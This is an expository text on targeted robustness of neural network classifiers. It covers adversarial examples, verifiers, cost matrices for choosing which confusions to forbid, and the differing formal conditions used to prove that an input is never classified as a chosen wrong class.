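# Targeted robustness of classifiers: proving, counting and preventing errors into one chosen wrong class

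## Classifiers, small changes to inputs, and errors into a chosen class

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of object, handwritten digits into 0 to 9, or computer files into malicious and harmless. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many parameters that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A network can do very well on new test data and still change its answer when someone alters an input very slightly. Robustness research studies how much an input can change before the classifier's answer changes. Targeted robustness concerns changes to one particular wrong answer.

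*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) introduced targeted robustness with the example of a self-driving car whose network labels traffic lights as red, yellow or green. The car's designers may want a guarantee that the network will never label a green light red or a red light green. They may tolerate the milder error of labelling a green light yellow, since the car can then slow down without breaking any traffic rule. Gopinath and colleagues thought the usual requirement, which rules out all wrong labels, was too strong for many networks to meet. A network that fails it might still meet the narrower requirement about red and green.

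The source class, y, is the true class of an input before any change. The target class, t, is the wrong class that the network must not assign to the changed input. The order of the pair matters because a network can be vulnerable to one error, such as classifying red as green, but not to the reverse.

### From an input to a class

A neural network does not output a class directly. It computes one number for each class, called a score or a logit, and the class with the largest score is the answer. Suppose that a picture of a green light gets 4.1 for green, 3.8 for yellow and 0.6 for red. The answer is green. Many networks then apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the winner stays the same. (A few networks use the opposite convention. In the aircraft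 collision-avoidance networks that Gopinath and colleagues examined, the lowest score marks the best action.)

The margin is the source class's score minus the target class's score. In the example, it is 0.3 against yellow and 3.5 against red. A change to the picture only has to close the gap of 0.3 to produce the answer yellow, but to produce red it has to close the gap of 3.5 and also raise red's score above yellow's.

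A margin is a difference between scores, so it doesn't directly measure how much the pixels must change before the classifier answers red. If tiny changes to the picture can change the scores a lot, a margin of 3.5 offers little protection. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, shows that a margin gives a guaranteed safe distance only when there is a known limit on how fast the scores can change.

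### Which changes count as small

Any claim about robustness applies to a specific set of changed inputs, called the perturbation region. Researchers most often define this region as all inputs within a chosen distance of one given input.

One common choice allows changes to at most r pixels. For black-and-white images, where changing a pixel means flipping it, the number of flipped pixels is the Hamming distance between the two images. Such a region is finite, and its size is easy to calculate. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. In black and white, the region with r = 1 contains 785 images, the original and one for each flipped pixel. With r = 2 it contains 307,721, with r = 3 it contains 80,315,705, and with r = 4 about 15.7 billion.

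The other common choice lets every pixel change at once, but each by at most a small amount ε. If brightness can take any value in a range, this region contains infinitely many images, so one can only measure what share of its volume has some property. Stored images have a limited number of brightness levels, which makes the region finite but, in practice, hardly smaller. Moving each of 784 pixels up or down by at most one level gives up to 3^784 images, a number with 375 digits.

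Both definitions approximate a change that leaves the true class as it was, which is harder to define. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls distance limits of this kind highly limited as models of real threats. Someone writing malware, for instance, can make large changes as long as the program still does its damage and the detector lets it through. The guide still defends the simple regions as an exercise, because a network that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. A network that withstands small pixel changes may still fail under realistic ones.

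Regions can also be defined by the kinds of change that occur in practice. In one set of problems from the yearly competition for verification programs, a second network produces slanted versions of a digit, and the programs must determine whether the classifier classifies all of them correctly.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input inside the perturbation region that the network misclassifies. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, pairs a picture of a panda with an altered copy that looks the same to people but that the network classifies as another animal. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and every sample they studied, they found an altered copy that was hard to tell from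 the original by eye and that the network misclassified.

Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial examples with random noise. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet the network still got 51 per cent of them right. They concluded that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. This limits what we can learn from ordinary testing. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

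A network is locally robust at an input if it assigns the source class to every input in the surrounding region, so that the region contains no adversarial example. The property is local because it covers only that region and gives no information about inputs outside it. Some definitions require only that the answer stay the same throughout the region, whether or not it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that this weaker guarantee can hold for a network that is confidently wrong about an input and everything near it.

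### Any wrong class, or one chosen class

In this literature, an attack is any deliberate search for an adversarial example, including one by engineers testing their own system. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs one class chosen beforehand, whereas any wrong class is enough for an untargeted attack.

Szegedy and colleagues already stated the problem in the targeted form: given an image and a label, find the nearest image to which the network gives that label. Their best-known figure shows unrelated photographs, altered almost invisibly, that the network all labels "ostrich". In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ranked an attacker's possible aims from the weakest, lowering the network's confidence, to the most demanding, forcing a specific input into a specific class. They tried all 90 ordered pairs of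 different digits and succeeded for every pair. Across 270,000 attempts, their success rate was 97.1 per cent, and successful attempts changed an average of about 32 of the 784 pixels.

However, the difficulty varied widely between pairs. It was easy to turn a 1 into another digit but very hard to turn another digit into a 1, while a 0 was hard to change into another digit and easy to produce from one. An average over all pairs would hide this difference, which is why errors from y to t should be kept separate from errors from t to y. In some applications, only one direction matters. Carlini and colleagues note that people who build malware detectors may care only about malicious files that are classified as harmless.

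Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, produced stronger targeted attacks that succeeded every time against a defence called defensive distillation. Earlier tests had suggested that this defence cut the success of known attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The number of pixels the new attacks had to change depended heavily on the target. On a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, they changed 48 pixels on average to get any wrong answer, 410 to get a wrong class picked at random, and about 5,200, less than 6 per cent of the image, to get the class hardest to reach. These numbers are upper limits, since a better search might succeed by changing fewer pixels.

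The problem remains open. Brau and colleagues (2026) describe a decade-long pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it stops the known attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it. They are describing attacks in general, but the same pattern can occur whether or not the attacker is aiming for a particular class.

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful than targeted ones, while Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) write in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that untargeted adversarial examples are easier to find but harder to defend against. Both statements are right. An attacker who can force any chosen class can also force some wrong class, so the targeted attacker is more powerful. Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against because the defender must rule out every wrong class instead of just one.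 This second point is more useful for the traffic light, since preventing green from being misclassified as red is easier than preventing every misclassification of green, and can succeed even when the broader defence fails.

### What a verifier returns

A failed attack proves very little, since the next one may work. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a property, such as "no input in this region gets the answer red", holds for a network throughout a region of inputs. It confirms that the property holds, returns an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or stops without an answer, often because it has run out of time.

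In the field's annual competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for giving up, and minus 150 for a wrong result (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce its counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. That check takes little computation, but there is no such simple test for a claim that a property holds for billions of inputs, and users have to rely on the method behind it.

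Soundness is therefore important. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". A sound verifier may still give up often. Completeness is about how often it gives up, and definitions differ. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it confirms every true property. Brau and colleagues call it complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. According to the description of the tool PyRAT in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the tool reaches a yes or a no, given enough time, on networks made of a common, simple type of unit called the ReLU, which covers both cases.

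Complete verification of ReLU networks can take a very long time. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on all cases as the networks grow. Many verifiers therefore begin with a faster calculation that puts limits on the scores. If green's score cannot fall below 2.0 anywhere in the region, and red's cannot rise above 1.5, the answer is never red and the proof is finished. If the limits overlap, the calculation is inconclusive, because green's true score may still be above red's throughout the region.

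Verifiers that are sound on paper can also fail in practice. *SoundnessBench* (2024) used 26 networks built with secret counterexamples and found real bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the competition in both 2025 and 2026. Szász and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Verifiers prove things about a network computed with exact arithmetic, but the computer in the car rounds its numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, for example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 instead of 1. They built networks that exploit such effects and misled every verifier they tested. A proof about the mathematical network therefore needs a further argument before it applies to the machine.

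Even a perfect verifier shows only whether a network assigns any input in a region to the target class t, not how many. For example, 80,315,705 images are within three flipped pixels of a given black-and-white digit. One network might assign just one of those images to t, and another might assign forty million. For both networks, a verifier would report that the error is possible and give one image as an example, but the two cases are very different for someone deciding whether to use the network. Work on targeted robustness therefore addresses whether any input in a region around a source-class input is assigned to t and, if so, how many are.

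## Setting the costs: why some confusions are worse than others

We must choose the wrong class t before we can prove that a network never outputs it or count how often it does. The choice looks easy for a traffic light, but a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999,000 ordered pairs of different classes, and nobody will look at most of them. The usual tool for choosing is a table of costs, which comes from an older field called cost-sensitive learning. That field mostly deals with accidental errors, so its methods only partly carry over to deliberate changes to the input.

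### Where the harm comes from

A wrong label does harm only when a person or machine acts on it. Elkan (2001) writes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that predicting a class means acting as if it were the true one. A car that labels a red light green drives into the junction, while one that labels a green light red brakes. These errors lead to different actions, so C(red, green) and C(green, red) need not be equal. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, where calling a malignant tumour benign harms the patient far more than calling a benign one malignant.

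The cost also depends on whether the action is reversible. A car that has stopped at a green light can start again a few seconds later, but a car that has entered a junction in front of crossing traffic often can't get back out. Backups matter too. If the driver is watching, or a radar detects the crossing car, some red-as-green errors end in hard braking instead of a crash, which lowers the average cost. The lower cost is justified only if the backup doesn't fail in the same situations as the classifier, and a second camera running the same network would catch very few of the errors.

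The cost C(y,t) is the harm of one error, so it shouldn't include how often the situation arises. Frequency enters the total harm separately, through the probability that the light is red, and including it in the cost would count it twice. Some cost matrices do use frequency, because their purpose is to correct for uneven class sizes. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for extracting rules and decision trees, fills its default matrix from the relative sizes of the classes, which favours the rare ones. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) distinguish studies that use costs for this purpose from studies that try to estimate the actual costs of errors. The two approaches often agree, because the rare class is often the dangerous one to miss. But when missing a rare class is harmless, a matrix built from frequencies still gives that error a high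 cost.

When someone changes an input deliberately, the attacker's potential gain also matters. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, note that flagging a harmless program as malicious has some cost in everyday use, but a malware author may benefit only when a malicious program passes as harmless. A system may therefore need one cost matrix for accidents and another for attacks. Xin and colleagues set a cost to zero where an attacker has no significant incentive to cause the error. This requires guessing who the attackers are. For example, someone who wants to block a road would want green lights to be read as red.

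### The cost matrix and the lowest expected cost

A cost matrix lists C(y,t) for every pair. The numbers below are invented. Rows give the true class and columns give the answer. (Elkan uses the opposite layout, so it is worth checking which one a paper follows.)

| True colour | Answer red | Answer yellow | Answer green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Yellow | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Green | 5 | 1 | 0 |

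Elkan's rule is to give the answer with the lowest expected cost. For each possible answer t, multiply each cost C(y,t) by the probability that the true class is y, and add up the results:

expected cost of answering t = Σ over y of P(y given the input) × C(y,t)

If the model gives red a probability of 10 per cent, green 90 per cent and yellow zero, answering green costs 0.10 × 100 = 10 on average, and answering red costs 0.90 × 5 = 4.5. The system should therefore answer red, although green is nine times as likely. More generally, if p is the probability of red, red is the better answer when 100p is greater than 5(1 − p), or when p exceeds 5/105, about 4.8 per cent. Elkan gives a similar case from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

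With yellow included, a cautious middle answer can have the lowest expected cost. Suppose the probabilities are 3 per cent red, 7 per cent yellow and 90 per cent green. The expected cost is 5.1 for green, 4.64 for red and 1.5 for yellow. The rule picks yellow because slowing down does little harm if the light is green and avoids most of the harm if it is red.

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes none of these decisions. For two classes, Elkan shows that the decision depends on a single threshold, which here follows from the ratio of 100 to 5. A designer therefore doesn't need to know what a crash costs in money, only how many needless stops would be as bad as running one red light, which is 20 in this example.

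It is easy to fill in a cost matrix inconsistently. Elkan criticises the costs published with a well-known set of German loan data, which are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two outcomes. Refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not they would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. Suppose the bank has one applicant with each of the four outcomes. It earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, a net loss of 4. Four good loans would earn it 4, a difference of 8, but the published matrix gives a difference of 6. The inconsistency affects comparisons of total cost between groups with different mixes of applicants. It doesn't change which applicants to refuse, since both ways of accounting reject anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. The traffic-light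 matrix has the same limitation, because it sets the cost of every correct answer to zero.

The rule also needs reliable probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 10 per cent of the cases to which it gives a 10 per cent chance of red really are red. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, report that the cost-based threshold is best for a calibrated model. Without calibration, a threshold of 4.8 per cent may be far too high or too low. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds that traditional methods force an answer in every case, even when passing the decision to a person would be safer.

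### Why the rule does not stop deliberate changes

The network computes its probabilities from the input, so an attacker who changes the input can make them wrong. The decision rule then makes the best decision for those wrong probabilities. Calibration on ordinary data doesn't help much, because it describes an average over normally occurring inputs, while an attacker searches for inputs on which the network is wrong.

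If a network turns two scores into probabilities with softmax, the rule with costs of 100 and 5 answers green only when green's score exceeds red's by at least the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. An ordinary classifier answers green whenever green's score is higher. If the network gives a red light a 99 per cent probability of being red, red's score leads by about 4.6. An attacker then has to shift the difference by about 4.6 to fool the ordinary classifier and by about 7.6 to fool the cost-based one. The rule makes the attack harder by a fixed amount of score, which does not by itself guarantee any minimum distance in pixels.

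Zhang and Evans tested this on handwritten digits, using costs loosely based on a cheque forger, who gains by making a digit look larger. Reading a digit as a larger one cost the square of the difference, so a 1 read as a 9 cost 64, and reading it as a smaller one cost 0.1. A network trained in the usual cost-sensitive way misread more of the unaltered test images than an ordinary network did (2.57 per cent instead of 0.91), but its errors were less costly, so the average cost per image fell from 0.054 to 0.016.

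They then let the brightness of every pixel change by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and added up the costs of all the errors that their proof method could not rule out. The result was 85.197 per image for both networks, the highest value possible on these test images under these costs, because the method could not rule out any wrong class for any digit. This is an upper limit on the harm, since an error that the method cannot rule out may still be impossible to cause. The guarantee did not improve at all, although the everyday cost had fallen by 70 per cent. Training against the changed inputs did improve the guarantee: the figure fell to 1.982 for a network trained to resist all errors equally, and to 0.915 when the costs were added to that kind of training.

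### Similar classes and harmful errors

Filling in a large matrix by hand is a lot of work, so many researchers use similarity between classes instead. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) calls its similarity measure "a stand-in for human-assigned penalties". A common version uses a tree of categories where, for example, dogs and cats meet at "mammal", while dogs and lorries meet only much higher up. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, measure the severity of an error by the height of the lowest category that contains both the true class and the predicted class.

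Distance in a hierarchy of categories is a poor measure of harm, as their own opening example shows. They write that mistaking a person at the roadside for a tree is a worse problem for a self-driving car than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. That is a judgement about what the car might hit. A hierarchy can get such a case right by luck, but it will get others badly wrong. Any sensible hierarchy of road objects would put red, yellow and green lights side by side under "traffic light", so mistaking a red light for a green one, and running it, would count among the mildest errors.

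Tree distance is also symmetric, so costs based on it always have C(y,t) = C(t,y). In a matrix written for the application, the two can differ. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), for example, uses a cost for mistaking an animal for a vehicle that can differ from the cost of mistaking a vehicle for an animal.

*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) applies the lowest-expected-cost rule with tree heights as costs, and proves that the rule never overturns an answer to which the network gives more than 50 per cent probability. If the favoured class and a rival meet at height h, switching to the rival adds h to the cost whenever the favoured class is true, which is more than half the time. Switching lowers the cost by at most h the rest of the time, so it always raises the expected cost. Costs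 taken from a tree therefore can't produce the caution of the traffic-light costs, under which a 95 per cent probability of green is not enough to answer green.

A training method can lower the average tree severity of a classifier's mistakes while raising their total severity. On a set of photographs in 608 classes, one of Bertinetto and colleagues' methods lowered the average severity of a mistake from 6.97 to 6.62. But the share of images it got wrong rose from 31.58 to 37.29 per cent, so the average severity over all images, counting correct answers as zero, rose from 2.20 to 2.47. Karthik and colleagues found that such methods mostly add mild mistakes, which lowers the average per mistake without removing the serious ones.

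Visual similarity helps show which errors are easy to cause, but not how harmful they are. Zhang and Evans examined a network trained to resist all errors equally. They could not rule out a change from 4 to 9 for about 10 per cent of the 4s, whereas the figure for 0 to 2 was under 1 per cent. Someone deciding where to spend effort needs to consider both ease and harm, since an easy error may be harmless and a terrible one nearly impossible to produce. Sometimes the harmful errors are also the easy ones. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides four medical grades into two safe and two critical ones, and finds that the model's uncertainty is concentrated between the two groups. The strongest confusion is between grades 0 and 2, which are not adjacent on the scale.

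A designer can set any costs, but a network will probably learn some of them less easily than others, which is a practical reason why similarity remains popular. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the classes in their tree and trained on the result, the severity scores became much worse. They concluded that the data may limit how well a network can learn relationships chosen for an application.

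### The objection that costs are guesses

Nobody measured the 100 and the 5 in the traffic-light example. The right numbers would also change with the place and the hour, since running a red light is less dangerous on an empty road at night than outside a school at eight in the morning. Flores and colleagues raise the same problem in prostate cancer screening. A missed cancer can kill, a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients weigh these harms differently.

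The costs can include some of this variation. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud exceeds about 3.8 per cent, but a $50 payment only above about 23 per cent. The bank can adjust its costs this way because it knows the amount of each payment, whereas a car may not have the data to tell whether it is near a school.

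Leaving the costs out is also a guess, because accuracy, the share of correct answers, treats all errors as equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Lombardo and colleagues give an example in which the more accurate classifier has the higher total cost. Of 100 cases, 20 are positive, and a missed positive costs 9 while a false alarm costs 1. A classifier that always answers "negative" is right 80 per cent of the time, and its total cost is 180. Another misses 5 positives and raises 30 false alarms, so it is right only 65 per cent of the time, but its total cost is 75.

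Several recent papers try to obtain costs from people or data. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) asks a decision-maker to compare models by their confusion matrices, tables of how often each true class receives each answer, and infers preferences from the choices. People may well find it easier to pick the better of two models than to put a number on the harm of a crash. The method is for classifiers that can return several labels at once, and its simplified form records only how many labels the classifier returned and whether the true class was among them. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) describes a type of measure that weights only the accuracy on each true class. Neither this measure nor the simplified form distinguishes one wrong class from another, so they can't express that reading red as green is worse than reading red as yellow.

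*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives each example its own cost, based on how far the people who labelled it agreed. With n votes for yes and m for no, the cost is the absolute value of log((n + 1)/(m + 1)). Ten votes to none gives about 2.4, and five against five gives 0. The cost is higher for clear-cut cases, where an error is harder to excuse. It doesn't measure the consequences of an error, so a picture that all ten people label the same way gets a high cost even if its label makes no difference to anyone.

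Another approach is to mark each pair only as forbidden or allowed, as Zhang and Evans do with a matrix of ones and zeros. This is often enough for a proof, because a proof that no input in the region turns red into green holds whether that error costs 100 or 10,000. Designers still have to decide how costly an error must be to be forbidden. Every wrong answer in the table above costs something, so if any cost counts, the costly target set of each colour contains both other colours and the requirement is as strict as ordinary local robustness. Forbidding only the pairs that cost 10 or more leaves three of the six: red to yellow, red to green and yellow to green. Any cut-off above 5 and up to 20 gives the same three, so the exact choice hardly matters here. But all forbidden pairs then count the same, so the matrix doesn't help designers decide what to give up first if a network can't meet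 the whole requirement.

A designer can rate errors as minor, serious or critical, much as vehicle safety standards rate the severity of injuries, without claiming that a critical error is exactly 20 times as bad as a minor one. These levels are enough to decide which pairs of classes to work on first. But they don't determine whether one critical error is worse than fifty serious ones, so a designer who has to trade errors against each other will need numerical costs, or at least a range.

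A rough range for the costs is often enough to make a choice. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of red, if a needless stop costs 5, answering red is the better choice whenever running a red light costs more than 45, whether the true figure is 50 or 1,000. In Lombardo and colleagues' comparison, the less accurate classifier has the lower cost whenever a missed positive costs more than twice as much as a false alarm, so people who disagree about whether the ratio is 5 or 50 can still agree on the classifier. If the ratio might be anywhere between 1 and 3, the choice depends on which side of 2 it falls, so the costs need to be estimated more precisely before anyone chooses.

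Lombardo and colleagues and Flores and colleagues both propose scores that average over a plausible range of costs. Flores and colleagues include only the thresholds that matter in practice, for example from 5 per cent (where a missed case is 19 times as costly as a false alarm) to 20 per cent (4 times as costly). This addresses an earlier complaint that a common score averages over costs no clinician would find plausible. One classifier can still be better at the low end of the range and another at the high end, which an average would not show, so it is safer to look at both ends as well.

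Uncertainty about the costs is easier to handle in proofs about chosen pairs. If the designers can't agree on whether reading red as yellow should be a forbidden error, they can include it and try to prove the stricter requirement. A proof that red is never read as yellow or green also satisfies the designers who only wanted to rule out green.

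## Writing the requirement: what "never classified as t" can mean

Designers who forbid a classifier from reading red as green must state that rule as a condition a program can check. Researchers have written this condition in at least four ways, and three of them are called "targeted robustness" or something very close to it. A network can meet one version and fail another, so a published result is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers checked.

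### Four conditions in one notation

Let x be an input of source class y, and let R be the perturbation region around it. For any changed input x′ in R, s_y(x′) is the score that the network gives to y, and s_t(x′) is the score that it gives to the target class t. (In the aircraft networks, where the lowest score wins, every inequality below reverses.)

Condition (a) comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, who study networks whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1. A network is "t-target-robust" in their sense if it never gives the answer t in the region:

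(a) for every x′ in R, the answer at x′ is not t

They assume that the true class of x is not t, since the requirement would otherwise forbid the right answer.

Gopinath and colleagues describe the same goal in words, but their verifier checks something else. It searches the region for an input where t scores at least as high as y. If there is none, the source class outscores the target everywhere, so the margin never falls to zero:

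(b) for every x′ in R, s_y(x′) > s_t(x′)

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, present a tool called ViTaX that works with a range of possible scores for each class. They require the whole range for y to lie above the whole range for t:

(c) the lowest value of s_y anywhere in R > the highest value of s_t anywhere in R

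Zhang and Evans start from a cost matrix and apply condition (b) to several targets at once. The costly target set of y, which they write as Ω with the source class as an index, contains every class t with C(y,t) above zero:

(d) for every t in the costly target set of y, and every x′ in R, s_y(x′) > s_t(x′)

### Which conditions imply which

Condition (c) implies (b). At any point x′ in the region, the score for y is at least the lowest value of s_y over the region, and the score for t is at most the highest value of s_t. Under (c), the lowest value of s_y is above the highest value of s_t, so y outscores t at x′.

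Condition (b) implies (a), because if y outscores t at x′, then t does not have the highest score there and can't be the classifier's output. A proof of (c) therefore also proves (b) and (a).

Neither implication works in reverse. For example, (b) can hold without (c). Suppose dimming a picture lowers all its scores together. The original scores are 6 for y and 4 for t, and in the darkest version they are 3 and 1. The margin is 2 throughout, so (b) holds. But the lowest score for y is 3 and the highest score for t is 4, so (c) fails. It compares y's score in the darkest version with t's score in the original, although no single picture has both.

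Requirement (a) can hold without (b). Suppose y scores 3, t scores 4 and a third class k scores 5. Then (b) fails because t outscores y, but the input doesn't violate (a) because the classifier outputs k.

This can easily happen in a real region. Suppose the unchanged input has scores of 5 for y, 1 for t and 3 for k, and these move steadily to 3, 4 and 5 as the change grows. Halfway along, k overtakes y and the answer becomes wrong. At 80 per cent of the way, t also overtakes y, but it never catches up with k, so the network never classifies the input as t.

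Leaving ties aside, (a) and (b) disagree only at inputs like this one. If t outscores y, the predicted class isn't y, so if it isn't t, it must be a third class. A counterexample to (b) therefore always reveals an error, though perhaps a harmless one.

Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexamples need not be inputs that the network assigns to t. In their tests on handwritten digits, they found a counterexample for every one of the nine wrong digits in eight of the ten regions. These counterexamples show that each wrong digit can outscore the right one somewhere in the region, but not that the network can be made to choose all nine. Their successful proofs are unaffected, since (b) is the stricter condition.

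### Several targets at once

Condition (b) for every wrong class gives local robustness, because if y outscores every wrong class throughout the region, the answer is always y. Condition (a) for every wrong class also gives local robustness, because y is then the only possible answer. The two conditions differ for a single target but are equivalent, apart from ties, when the targets include every wrong class.

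Requiring condition (c) for every wrong class is stricter than local robustness, because the scores it compares can come from different inputs. Wang and colleagues use this as their standard, untargeted definition. For the targeted version, they also describe an optional constraint meant to ensure that t is the main rival: t's highest possible score must exceed that of every other wrong class. But if y's lowest score is above t's highest, and t's highest is above that of every other wrong class, then y beats every class, which guarantees full local robustness. Their main evaluation omits the optional constraint, so its guarantees concern only t.

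Forbidding only the costly errors is a middle option between forbidding a single target class and forbidding every wrong class. Suppose the designers forbid only the traffic-light errors with a cost of 10 or more. For red lights, the classifier must then meet the full local robustness requirement. For yellow lights, it must only avoid the answer green, and for green lights it has no requirement, because none of the errors there cost 10 or more.

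Zhang and Evans leave classes with an empty set out of their error rate. Suppose a test has 100 pictures of each colour, and the proof succeeds for 80 red lights and 90 yellow ones. It fails for 30 of the 200 red and yellow pictures, so the cost-sensitive robust error is 15 per cent. Including the green lights would lower the error to 10 per cent, even though the classifier would be the same.

The summed cost they reported for the cheque forger, which they call robust cost, can exceed the harm of any single error. If the proof rules out neither yellow nor green for a red light, that light contributes 20 + 100 = 120. But the classifier gives a changed picture only one label, so a single error does at most 100 in harm. The sum is still useful for training, because ruling out any one target lowers it.

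### Ties

If red and green tie for the highest score, the answer depends on the tie-breaking rule. The networks in *BDD4BNN* return whichever tied class comes first in the list, so if green comes before red, a tie on a picture of a red light produces the answer green. The inequality in (b) therefore has to be strict. If (b) only required y to score at least as high as t, it would allow the tie and would no longer imply (a).

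The papers are not entirely consistent about ties. DeepSafe's search counts a tie as a violation, so finding no violation proves the strict inequality, but the formula Gopinath and colleagues give for the result allows ties. Zhang and Evans require a positive margin when they describe earlier methods, but their own definition also accepts a margin of zero.

The tie rule hardly matters for ordinary networks, because two scores with many decimal places are rarely exactly equal. It matters more for networks built from +1 and −1, because each final score is a sum of such terms plus a constant, and a sum of 100 terms can take only 101 different values. Zhang and colleagues build the rule into their conditions by requiring the winning class to score strictly higher than every class before it in the list and at least as high as every class after it. A designer who doesn't know the tie rule can instead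 require the margin to stay above some small positive number, which also leaves some room for rounding differences between a proof and the machine that runs the network.

### Why condition (a) is harder to check

Condition (a) is closest to what the designer of the traffic-light system wants, yet many tools check (b) or (c). One reason is that to prove (b), a verifier only has to show that a single quantity, s_y(x′) − s_t(x′), stays above zero throughout the region.

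For (a), at every input some class must beat t, but it can be a different class at different inputs. Suppose that from one end of a region to the other, y's score falls steadily from 6 to 3, k's rises steadily from 3 to 6, and t's stays at 4. Only y beats t near the first end, and only k does near the other. The larger of y's and k's scores is lowest in the middle, where both are 4.5, so t never wins. A verifier can't prove this by showing that y always beats t, or that k always does, because neither is true. It has to compare t's score with the larger of the other two, or split the region and use a different class in each part.

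A counterexample to (b) has to satisfy only one comparison, between t and y, while a counterexample to (a) needs t to beat every other class at the same input. That takes 9 comparisons in a network with ten classes and 999 in a network with 1,000. The extra comparisons may not make an exact search much harder, since they also rule out many candidates. They are more of a problem for methods that calculate bounds on the scores, because the bounds for each pair of classes can be too loose to show that at least one rival beats t at every input.

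Condition (c) is the easiest to check if a verifier already calculates limits on every score, since it only requires comparing two numbers for each target. As before, the check is inconclusive if the limits overlap.

### Letting the answer move within an allowed set

Designers can also list the answers that may replace one another, instead of the answers that must never occur. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) do this in *Relaxing Local Robustness* because some inputs have no single right answer. One of their examples is EuroSAT, a collection of small satellite pictures with ten land-use labels. A picture of a motorway crossing a river has only one official label, but "highway" and "river" would both be reasonable, so an attacker who can only switch the answer between them does little harm.

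Leino and Fredrikson show that requiring the k highest-scoring classes to remain the same set, in any order, can be stricter than local robustness, although it looks like a relaxation. Suppose the three highest scores are 9, 4 and 3.8, and each can move by up to 0.5 within the region. The top class cannot change, so the network is locally robust, but the second and third classes can swap places, which changes the set of the top two. Their first definition, relaxed top-K robustness, avoids this by accepting a stable set of any size up to K, where a stable set of size one is ordinary local robustness.

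Their other definition, affinity robustness, adds that the stable set must lie within one of several allowed groups, called affinity sets. The answer at any changed input always belongs to the stable set, so if t is not in that set, condition (a) holds. The reverse isn't true, because (a) allows any answers other than t, however much they vary. (Read literally, their formula lets the size of the stable set differ from one changed input to another. Their program certifies one size for the whole region, which is stricter.)

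On EuroSAT, a network trained for ordinary local robustness was correct and certified on 74.9 per cent of the test pictures. The figure rose to 79.8 per cent when any class could form a group with highway and river, and to 81.9 per cent when two types of cropland could also join. With stable sets of any three classes, it reached 90.8 per cent. Each step weakens the guarantee, so the networks did not necessarily improve by that much. Still, a few reasonable confusions seem to account for nearly half of the gap between the strictest and the loosest requirement. Leino and Fredrikson also report that about 80 per cent of the certified pictures had a guarantee for a single answer, so most of the guarantees were tighter than they had to be.

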